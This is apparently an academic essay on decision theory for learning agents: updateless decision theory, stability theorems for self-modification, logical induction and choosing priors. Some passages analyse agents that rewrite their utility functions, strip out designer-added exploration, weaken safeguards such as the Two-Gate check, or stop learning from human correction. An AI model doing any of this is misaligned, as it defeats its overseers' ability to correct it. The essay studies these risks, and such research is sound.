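The researcher Abram Demski discusses this argument in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay about updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that is best according to its original prior. An imaginary critic in the essay cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who found that valuing beliefs by the decisions they lead to tends to produce a proper scoring rule. The critic concludes that an agent will always consider its own beliefs the most valuable to have.

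This conclusion requires three assumptions, each of which can fail. The agent must be able to write out the alternative beliefs in full, it must know what its own prior implies, and its beliefs must affect the world only through its actions.

### Deferring to beliefs it cannot write out

Demski replies to the critic that Alice can consider Bob's beliefs more accurate than her own, perhaps because he has more information, as long as she doesn't know those beliefs in detail. She can think the same about her own later beliefs.

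Suppose a second program has seen the warning light and can also detect whether the pump rattles, so its credence in a fault is either 0.9 or 0.7, as in the earlier example. The first program, whose credence is 0.8, would not move to 0.9 or 0.7 on its own. But it would adopt the second program's credence, whichever it is, because it expects that credence to be more accurate than its own.

The critic accepts that such deference is rational but denies that it requires a change of prior. The first program can treat the second program's credence as evidence. If it learns that this credence is 0.9, it conditionalizes on that fact and reaches 0.9 itself.

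Demski answers that this may take more room than the agent has. To conditionalize on another reasoner's beliefs, an agent needs a prior over all the beliefs that reasoner might have, so it must contain a model of the reasoner. That is easy for a single credence about a pump. But suppose an agent tracks 20 yes-or-no claims, which combine into about a million possibilities, and expects an upgrade that will let it track 30, which combine into about a billion. Fully describing the upgraded agent's beliefs would take a list of about a billion probabilities, and the present agent would need a prior over all such lists. It could adopt the new beliefs when they arrived, but it couldn't plan in advance for every set of beliefs it might receive.

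The critic then suggests that adopting a successor's beliefs is just a less resource-intensive approximation to updating on them. Demski worries that this still treats an agent that never leaves its prior as the ideal. He thinks agents are also uncertain about which prior they should endorse, and that extra memory wouldn't remove that uncertainty. The size problem alone doesn't establish this claim. It shows that a bounded agent may have to replace its prior, but the critic can still say a replacement is good only if it comes close to what updating would have produced.

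An agent that can't model its successor also can't check the successor's conclusions one by one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which requires a theory of trust to allow for agents that can't predict what their successors will do. Such an agent must rely on general properties of its successor, for example that it will have all the present evidence and more, and that nobody will have tampered with it.

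None of this justifies adopting a prior of 0.7 that the program wrote out itself, just as swapping credences with a better-informed colleague doesn't. The case is harder if a later version of the program will have changed its prior for reasons the present version can't yet follow. The present version should then defer to the later one only if it believes such changes tend to improve accuracy, and it has to base that belief on its present prior.

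### Not knowing what the prior implies

No real agent knows everything its prior implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of any logical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian would already be certain of the digit. A real program might give each possible digit a credence of 10%, then calculate the answer and become certain of it, changing its credences by thinking rather than by observing anything new.

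Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for such changes. They consider a reasoner that has new credences each day, and treat these credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices.

A *trader* is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy or sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't make it jump from buying to selling. The time needed to compute each day's strategy must grow at most polynomially with the number of days. We value the trader's holdings in every possible world that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.

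For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked only $4.50, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing.

A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run one. Because each trader's orders vary continuously with prices, there are always prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

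*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, explains why such a market reasons well. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. This has several consequences:

- The price of every sentence eventually settles down, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
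- The settled prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if proving it would take far longer than n days.
- If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

A logical inductor also comes to satisfy a version of the Reflection principle, meaning that its current credence in a claim is close to the credence it expects to have later. Its trust in its later self therefore follows from the market standard and needs no separate justification.

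These guarantees mostly concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from those changes. For example, if we set every price to zero on day 23, the inductor would recover, whereas a Bayesian can never raise a credence of zero.

An inductor's credences on any given day, including the first, therefore don't permanently constrain its later ones. Only the procedure for setting prices stays fixed. This makes the standard much less strict than conditionalization, but an agent can't use it to judge whether a change it made today was a good one. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge.

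Working out what a prior implies doesn't always give an agent a reason to change it. The engineer could reject her vague-looking prior for repairs because its implications conflicted with her other judgments. A program whose only judgments come from that prior has nothing to check it against, so it would only learn that it assigns high probability to extreme success rates.

An agent can also learn about logic by ordinary conditionalization. The obvious method is to start with a computable prior over sentences and update on each theorem as the agent hears of it. But according to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, someone who chooses the order of the theorems can then push the agent's credences up and down as many times as they like, while telling it only truths.

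Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this by also covering the order in which proofs will appear. It models the sentences the reasoner will see proved as a sequence built by drawing sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence some chance, and discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it conditionalizes on that sentence having come next in the sequence.

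The reasoner's credence in an unsettled sentence can't fall below the chance that the sentence is drawn next. If a sentence has a 1% chance on each draw and its negation has a 2% chance, the reasoner's credence in the sentence stays between 1% and 98% until something settles the question. Its credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences it eventually sees proved, not on the order. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a similar prior that draws computer programs, which print whole lists of sentences. Such a prior could give positive probability to some infinite lists, which matters because many mathematical theories have infinitely many axioms.

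Eisenstat's result shows that a reasoner can be ignorant of logical facts and learn from proofs without ever replacing its prior. Logical ignorance makes it harder for an agent to compare its prior with others, but doesn't by itself force the agent to choose a new one.

### When beliefs affect the world directly

Immodesty compares the accuracy of different credences while holding the facts fixed, which fails if the facts depend on the credence. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If your credence will be 50%, the claim is true, so you should be certain of it. But if you are certain of it, the claim is false. No credence is stable for someone who knows exactly what their own credence will be. A logical inductor that faces a long series of such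 claims eventually prices them extremely close to 80 cents, so that no fast trader can tell which side of 80 the price will fall on.

Someone may reward the agent for having a particular prior. Suppose an insurer reads the pump program's code and takes 1 off the premium if the prior for a fault is at least 0.7. The program calculates that raising its prior to 0.7 would cost it 0.5 in needless shutdowns, for a net gain of 0.5. It should make the change even though it considers 0.5 the more accurate prior.

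In a stranger example, Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for using a decision theory that the lizards favour. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent will preserve its way of thinking has to exclude such cases, because the environment could otherwise punish the agent for staying the same. Demski and colleagues exclude them with a *fairness assumption* that an agent's results depend only on how it behaves. Under this assumption, an environment can punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

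### Judging changes by current goals

A parallel argument concerns an agent's goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them. Hibbard argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions, which measure how good each outcome is.

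In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next. They compare three types of agent.

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Foresees how a modification will change its actions? | Result |
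|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | No | Adopts a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | Is indifferent to modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | Makes only modifications that are harmless by its current utility function |

A chess-playing agent might discover a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would do this and no longer care about winning. A realistic agent would foresee that the change would make it play worse, so it would leave its utility function alone. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, at least in the situations that the agent's own choices lead to.

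An agent could make something like the hedonistic mistake with priors too. Suppose the pump program rated each prior by that prior's own probabilities. More extreme priors would have lower expected error, reaching 0 for a prior of 0 or 1. The program would make itself certain that there was a fault, or certain that there was none, before seeing any light. So the simple argument for keeping a prior depends on the agent using its current prior to judge the alternatives.

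Everitt and colleagues don't let their agents edit the prior directly. Each agent's probabilities for what it will observe are fixed, nonzero for every possible observation, and independent of how it has modified itself. The last condition excludes cases like the insurer's discount. But their result applies indirectly to priors, because an agent that acts on a new prior is following a new policy. A realistic agent may switch to any policy that is equally good by its original probabilities. The pump program could therefore change its prior to 0.6, which leads to the same decisions as 0.5, but wouldn't change it to 0.7.

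This stability is harmful if the original prior is bad. An agent that acts optimally by its own prior may explore too little to discover that the prior is wrong. Designers can correct for this by making the agent sometimes try actions that look worse. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove this feature because such exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

### Rewriting the list of hypotheses

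An agent might also change which hypotheses it can consider. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first posted as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such an agent can still learn. Their definition of learning is demanding. Given enough data, the agent must be very likely to find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one available, and the amount of data needed must not depend on the process that produces it.

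Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves the fit. With 20 data points, polynomials of degree 19 can match any pattern of labels. If the labels came from tossing a fair coin, the agent would raise the degree until it fit them perfectly, but it would have learned nothing about new points and would classify them correctly only half the time.

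The *VC dimension* of a set of hypotheses is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to 19, it is 20. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn in their sense if and only if the set of all hypotheses it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each set separately is not enough, because an agent that considered only one hypothesis at a time could still move among infinitely many.

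A proposed safeguard called Two-Gate allows an edit only if it improves the agent's results on separate test data by a certain margin and the new hypotheses belong to a family with a limited VC dimension, chosen before anyone looks at the test data. With high probability, every edit that meets both conditions reduces the true error rate by at least a set minimum. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best possible rate is 10%, and the minimum reduction is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten such edits.

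The safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a regress, since whatever protects the gates needs protection too, and don't claim to have fully solved it. A hierarchical model has a similar limit, because an agent using it can learn about every level except the top one.

An agent that crosses Wang and colleagues' boundary loses their guarantee, but it may still learn. The guarantee assumes no prior and has to hold whatever process produces the data, so the agent can't rely on some patterns being more plausible than others. A Bayesian could consider polynomials of every degree from the start and give each degree half the prior probability of the one below it. The VC dimension would be infinite, so the guarantee would not apply, but the Bayesian would still expect, under its own prior, to learn well. Wang and colleagues themselves note that modern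 neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts, partly because of favourable inductive biases.

Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also relies on a special type of agent. Its utility function directly rewards more flexible hypotheses, and it makes any edit that it can prove brings an immediate gain. A realistic agent of the type Everitt and colleagues describe would look further ahead and might foresee that extra flexibility would make its predictions worse.

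*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on this work to argue that a self-modifying agent could lose the ability to learn from human correction. It recommends that developers focus on keeping such agents teachable rather than on how they behave today. The worry is reasonable, but preventing an agent from modifying itself wouldn't guarantee that it stayed teachable. An agent that keeps its original prior and conditionalizes perfectly will still ignore any correction to which that prior assigned zero probability.

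## Agents that keep acting on their original prior

An agent that conditionalizes perfectly never replaces its prior, but it acts on its posterior. An *updateless agent* keeps following the policy that is best according to its original prior, whatever it observes. Wei Dai proposed this approach, called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

A policy lists a response to everything the agent might observe, so an updateless agent still reacts to evidence. In the earlier shutdown example, the best policy under the pump program's prior is to shut the pump down if the warning light comes on and run it otherwise. A program that updated on the light would do the same. Dai gives a similar example, in which an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn. The best policy, judged before the first draw, makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who updates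 after every draw.

The two kinds of agent agree whenever the result of acting on one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. The expected value of a policy is then a sum with one term for each observation, and the agent can maximize each term separately. They can disagree when somebody predicts the agent's choices and responds to the prediction.

### Counterfactual mugging

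The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In the version Demski and colleagues use, Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent had no chance to promise anything in advance, and now Omega tells it that the coin has landed heads.

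An agent that updates on this news gives tails a probability of zero, so it sees paying as a loss of $10 and refuses. Under the original prior, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The updateless agent therefore pays.

The updating agent refuses to pay, even though it would have agreed to if someone had asked before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two most common decision theories both have this inconsistency. An updating agent that expected such offers would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it would pay. The earlier arguments that conditionalization keeps a reasoner's choices consistent with its plans don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent's payoff after tails doesn't depend on what it would do after heads.

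The drawback of the updateless agent's consistency is that the weights in its calculation never change. Evidence can correct an updating agent that starts with too much credence in some possibility, but an updateless agent can become certain that the possibility is false and still give it the original weight when choosing what to do.

Commenters on Nesov's post found an early example of this. They imagined a second being, No-mega, that rewards anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega pays $100, and the agent's prior gives a probability of p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth $45 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth $100 × p, so the agent should refuse if p is above 9/29, or about 0.31. If its prior put p at 0.4, it will refuse Omega even when it knows for certain that it has met Omega. It will keep acting on 0.4 whatever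 evidence it sees, even if 0.4 was a poor estimate to start with.

### The stability theorems

People who favoured UDT had long supposed that an updateless agent would not want to modify itself, but nobody had published a proof. Demski and colleagues gave several in 2025, which they describe as mathematical sketches. The proofs cover two versions of UDT, both due to Dai. Here u is the agent's utility and E_p is the expected value under its prior p.

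- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy π at once, to maximize E_p(u | my policy is π).
- UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present observation o, to maximize E_p(u | my response to o is a).

Neither formula conditions on the agent having actually observed o, which is what makes them updateless.

According to Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. The proof needs only the fairness assumption from the previous section, that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two are equally good under the fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so no earlier version of the agent has to trust a later one.

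UDT 1.0 is more realistic, because it works out responses as it needs them, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its prior makes it more than two thirds confident that it presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. An agent with this problem would have reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

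Theorem 3 is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, if the agent would have given the new response anyway.
- The agent is certain that the response it would choose for the other observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses, which rules out cases like the two buttons.
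- It expects a response chosen by maximizing to turn out at least as well as the best response it could name now.
- It is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, although it needn't know which action the rule will select.

The proof compares a modification with the best pair of responses, one to the present observation and one to the other. By the second assumption, the modification can't be worth more than that pair. The remaining assumptions let the agent expect its later self to choose the second response without being modified. The agent can therefore do at least as well by choosing the first response and not modifying its later self.

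This is closer to real trust, because the agent relies on knowing how its later self decides rather than what it will decide. But the assumptions are demanding. Demski and colleagues call the limits on modification severe, and compare the fourth assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubts that the fairness assumptions hold in practice. Suppose a human decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and the resulting superintelligence faces the same decision a thousand years later. The human's choice is probably correlated with other humans' choices, and the superintelligence's choice with other superintelligences' choices. The human may therefore not want to leave the decision to the later system, even if both are updateless. Demski answers that every such theorem needs assumptions, and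 that this assumption is in the spirit of the theory. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it offers little help to anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real AI.

Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

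Both theorems hold the prior p fixed and use it to calculate every expected value, including that of any proposed modification. An agent that gives No-mega a prior probability of 0.4 can satisfy the assumptions just as well as one that gives it 0.1. The theorems therefore show that an updateless agent would keep its way of choosing, but they provide no evidence that its prior is worth keeping.

### When the evidence should count

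Demski and colleagues also consider a mugging with a biased coin. Before any tosses, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the toss that matters. Whether the agent should use them depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done after heads, given the demonstration tosses it actually saw. If q is the probability of heads given those tosses, the expected value of paying is $100 × (1 − q) − $10 × q, so the agent should pay only if q is below 10/11, or about 0.909. After nine heads in ten demonstration tosses, q is 10/12, or about 0.833, and the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten, q is 11/12, or about 0.917, and it should refuse. The agent behaves exactly as if it had updated on the demonstration tosses but not on the final toss.

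In Version B, Omega considers every set of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across all of them. The agent should ignore the demonstration and treat the final toss as fair, because the average bias is 0.5. It should pay even after seeing ten heads in a row, because its willingness to pay then raises its chance of a reward in all the other cases.

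An updateless agent with a sensible prior can thus learn whenever learning is useful according to that prior. But a real agent's earliest beliefs may not be sensible. Under logical induction, the market-based theory described earlier, an agent's first credences can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't had time to think. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to treat its later thinking as Version A treats the demonstration tosses, so that terrible initial beliefs do little damage. They don't yet know what conditions on the prior would ensure this.

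### Adopting the prior one should have had

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) discuss a more specific defect, a prior that leaves out a relevant possibility. They worry that advanced AI systems might commit to policies too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first can force the other to swerve. An AI system in a similar contest has a reason to commit before its rivals do, and therefore before it has thought of everything that matters.

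A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan even when its awareness later grows. An *open-minded* one adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at the start, then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with its past actions. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the new prior. They mention reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the ratios between the old probabilities, but accept that it has exceptions.

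Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves when the opponent dares, and 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice would dare regardless, and dares if it predicts that she would swerve in response. A reckless opponent always dares. Alice's prior probability that her opponent is reckless is p.

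| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Reckless opponent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10. At first, however, she has never thought of reckless opponents. She expects any opponent to back down if she always dares, so she adopts that policy. Then her opponent dares, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be reckless.

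A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what p should have been at the outset. If she settles on 0.2, always daring was worth −2, so she swerves. If she settles on 0.05, always daring was worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. She is still updateless, even though she has changed her prior. An agent that updated would swerve in both cases, because once the opponent has dared, daring back is worth −10 and swerving is worth −1.

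A normal opponent can exploit this. If it predicts that Alice will settle on a p of 0.2, it dares so that she thinks of reckless opponents and swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the same opponent swerve and got 0.

Macé and colleagues consider an agent that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't expose it to this kind of exploitation. In this game, such an agent must always dare. But with p at 0.2, always daring is worth −2 by Alice's revised prior, while swerving is worth −1. She therefore can't choose the better policy by that prior and also be safe from exploitation.

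They prefer optimality, and the table supports them. A fully informed Alice with the same prior would have planned to swerve from the start, and a normal opponent would have dared her then too. She loses 1 to normal opponents because reckless ones are common enough to be worth avoiding. She is still under pressure to commit early, since opponents now gain by drawing her attention to reckless types. It also matters a great deal that 0.2 is the prior she should have had, and not one she adopted because of her opponent's behaviour.

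An open-minded agent might also choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if at least one of three conditions held: open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent expects open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others treat closed-minded agents differently. For example, a rival may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make the agent's commitment to that policy more effective.

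### Lizard World

Alice's prior lacked a hypothesis, but Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a prior can also cause problems by including too many. A learning agent needs a broad prior to find out which world it is in, but a broad prior gives some probability to very strange worlds.

One of these is the Lizard World from the previous section, if the lizards reward agents that would act everywhere else as if they had updated. Suppose an agent's prior assigns a probability of 0.5 each to ending up there and ending up on Earth, where it will meet Omega. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the $45 the agent expects from a policy of paying Omega, it will refuse to pay on Earth, even after it has become certain that it is on Earth, where there are no lizards.

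Lizard World could have this effect even if it were improbable. If the reward were worth $1 million, a prior probability of 1 in 20,000 would be enough. A prior broad enough to cover every computable world would include many such worlds, whose inhabitants would make conflicting demands, and the agent's behavior on Earth could depend on which imaginary creatures offered the largest reward.

A commenter objects that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone with a high prior for a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. The commenter blames the prior and concludes that a reasonable one would avoid both problems. Demski grants the comparison but thinks updateless agents are worse off, because the methods that help an updating agent with such hypotheses don't help with the lizards. He is right when evidence is available, since an updating agent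 that learns it is not in Lizard World can forget about the lizards, while an updateless agent already knows this and acts the same way regardless.

Demski's other example is an endless mugging based on a single coin toss. Every week, Omega cites the same toss and asks for $100. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. By the original prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Several commenters didn't, and one pointed out that this is just a single mugging with a recurring charge. Demski now considers Lizard World the more persuasive example, and it is, because it gives a reason to distrust the prior, whereas a fair coin doesn't.

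### Learning eventually, and the reply

Demski suggests a condition called *eventual learning*. At time t, the agent acts as an updateless agent would if its prior were the beliefs it had, or would have had, after updating on everything up to some earlier time f(t). The cut-off f(t) may lag far behind t, but it must grow without limit, so that this prior eventually takes every observation into account.

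With a lag of ten weeks, the agent in the endless mugging pays ten times and then stops, because by the eleventh week it has updated on the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. An agent that had known for more than ten weeks that it was on Earth would ignore the lizards. This combination is attractive, but the length of the lag is arbitrary, and a lag of zero would make the agent an ordinary updating one. Demski uses the condition to show how easily a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

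The essay's imaginary critic replies that any updating gives the agent a reason to modify itself. At the start, the agent values each later payment in the endless mugging at $4,950 and can foresee that it will stop paying after ten, so it would like to rewrite itself to never stop. The critic adds that UDT departs from the best play in the agent's actual situation only for a good reason, and that eventual learning requires the agent to ignore that reason.

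Demski first answered, in 2024, that nobody had proved UDT free of the same problem. The 2025 theorems weaken that answer by showing that, under their assumptions, an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself. His stronger answer is that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. The critic's calculation uses the original prior to value the later payments, and a calculation like this always recommends the policy that is best according to whichever prior it uses. The argument therefore shows what an agent would do if it fully trusted its original prior, but not that the agent, or anyone designing it, ought to trust that prior.

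Demski imagines that we can build an updateless AI with the correct human goals and want to give it our own prior. We have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to work out which is ours. If it stayed updateless about this question, it would keep compromising between the two, which could be disastrous by the standards of the right one. Even the critic agrees that the AI should learn which is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

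A commenter replies that this update is no safer than any other. Some being could punish an agent for revising its prior on reflection, just as Omega penalizes it for updating on a coin, and no general rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones. The commenter is right, and Demski accepts that clean results will have to assume that such cases don't arise. He would settle for an agent that pays some of the time, gaining part of the benefit of being updateless without losing too much in the actual world.

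Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this compromise into a definite rule. Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and an AI will soon learn which. It can fill the universe with rainbows, worth 100 to people who value them, or with puppies, worth 90 to people who value those. If each group cares only about the world where humans have its values, following the evidence is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 50, so an updateless AI would follow the evidence. But if each group cares equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 100, compared with 95 for following the evidence. The updateless AI would then make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

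Demski proposes choosing the policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the policy must do at least as well as an AI that updated would. Among such policies, the AI picks the one that maximizes the product of the two gains above that level. This rules out always making rainbows, which would achieve nothing under the puppy hypothesis. The chosen policy is still the best one under some prior, but that prior is a "fair" one produced by the bargaining rather than the AI's honest prior.

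The rule has a serious weakness when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities to outcomes. Raising expected utility under one then lowers it under the other, so the product can't rise above zero and the AI has no reason to prefer outcomes that are better under the remaining hypotheses. A commenter also objects that if both groups truly don't care which world they are in, rainbows are the right answer. Demski replies that the 50% represents our ignorance of our true values, and that bargaining protects those values whichever they are. They disagree about whether to maximize expected value under one's explicit prior or to insure against that prior being wrong.

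In a later essay, *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT", since a decision problem doesn't come with one. He suggests storing the prior alongside the posterior as part of the agent's current state, so that the prior could change when the agent acquires new concepts. The agent would then need a standard for deciding which changes to accept, and the stability theorems can't provide one because they assume a fixed prior.

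## Choosing the inductive bias of a learning machine

Like an updateless agent, any machine that learns needs someone to supply its prior. Engineers usually do this indirectly, by choosing a network's structure, starting weights and length of training, which together produce the machine's inductive bias. They can also use data to choose the bias, but then they risk counting the data twice, as does a Bayesian who revises a prior.

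### Why no learner can do without a bias

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which many people read as showing that no learning algorithm is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and each time predicts, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If the eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2, including the rule that always expects a change. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that we have no a priori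 basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that all histories are equally probable, because it makes learning impossible. Even after ten tasty breakfasts in a row, the next is as likely to be bad as good, since both continuations are equally probable. A reasoner who instead considers every *rate* of tasty breakfasts equally plausible would expect the next to be tasty with probability 11/12. Both priors are uniform, one over histories and the other over rates, but only the second lets past breakfasts count as evidence about future ones. Wolpert would have to justify using the first prior, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that he hasn't.

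They accept the weaker conclusion that every rule whose only input is data fails in some case where another rule would succeed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a proof of this kind in 1963. For any computable prediction rule, we can write a program that runs the rule and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The rule is then wrong about every output of the program, while a second rule that contains the program predicts them all correctly.

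Many standard algorithms, however, take both data and a second input that Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. Bayesian updating, for example, requires a prior. We can justify such an algorithm relative to its model. If the prior expresses what you believe, you should expect the Bayesian prediction to have the lowest error. This explains why Bayesian learning is better than a method that picks the prediction with the highest expected error.

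The model itself still needs support. An engineer might defend a prior for one pump with records from other pumps, and defend the use of those records with further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this chain of justifications may never end. But defending a model this way is more manageable than showing that the universe as a whole is favourable to learning, and it allows evidence from elsewhere to improve a bias.

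### A universal prior still leaves a choice

Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, from the 1960s, seems to offer a way to avoid choosing. It gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and more to simpler ones. Imagine feeding random bits, as a program, to a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of some data x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

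A 10-bit program adds about one in a thousand to this sum, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The length of a program depends on which computer we use, the *reference machine*. One machine can imitate another by running a translator first, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that this makes prediction fairly robust to the choice of machine. When the data follow a computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so switching machines changes this limit only by a constant. The constant may be huge, but the predictor learns the right answer after every guess, so it eventually recovers from a bad choice of machine.

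An agent learns the consequences of only the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealized agent that has a universal prior over environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that a bad reference machine can ruin its behaviour.

The *dogmatic prior* can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. It gives most of its weight to an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first departure. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent assigns a credence of 0.91 to this environment and 0.09 to the ordinary possibilities, so the expected value of departing from the policy is at most 0.09. If the agent expects the policy to earn 0.2, it will keep following it, even if another policy would actually earn 1.

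Evidence can't correct this, because the trap and the ordinary possibilities give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it obeys. The agent's credence in the trap therefore stays at 0.91 forever, even though it conditionalizes perfectly and gives every computable environment a positive probability. So avoiding credences of zero is not enough to make a prior safe for an agent that chooses its own evidence.

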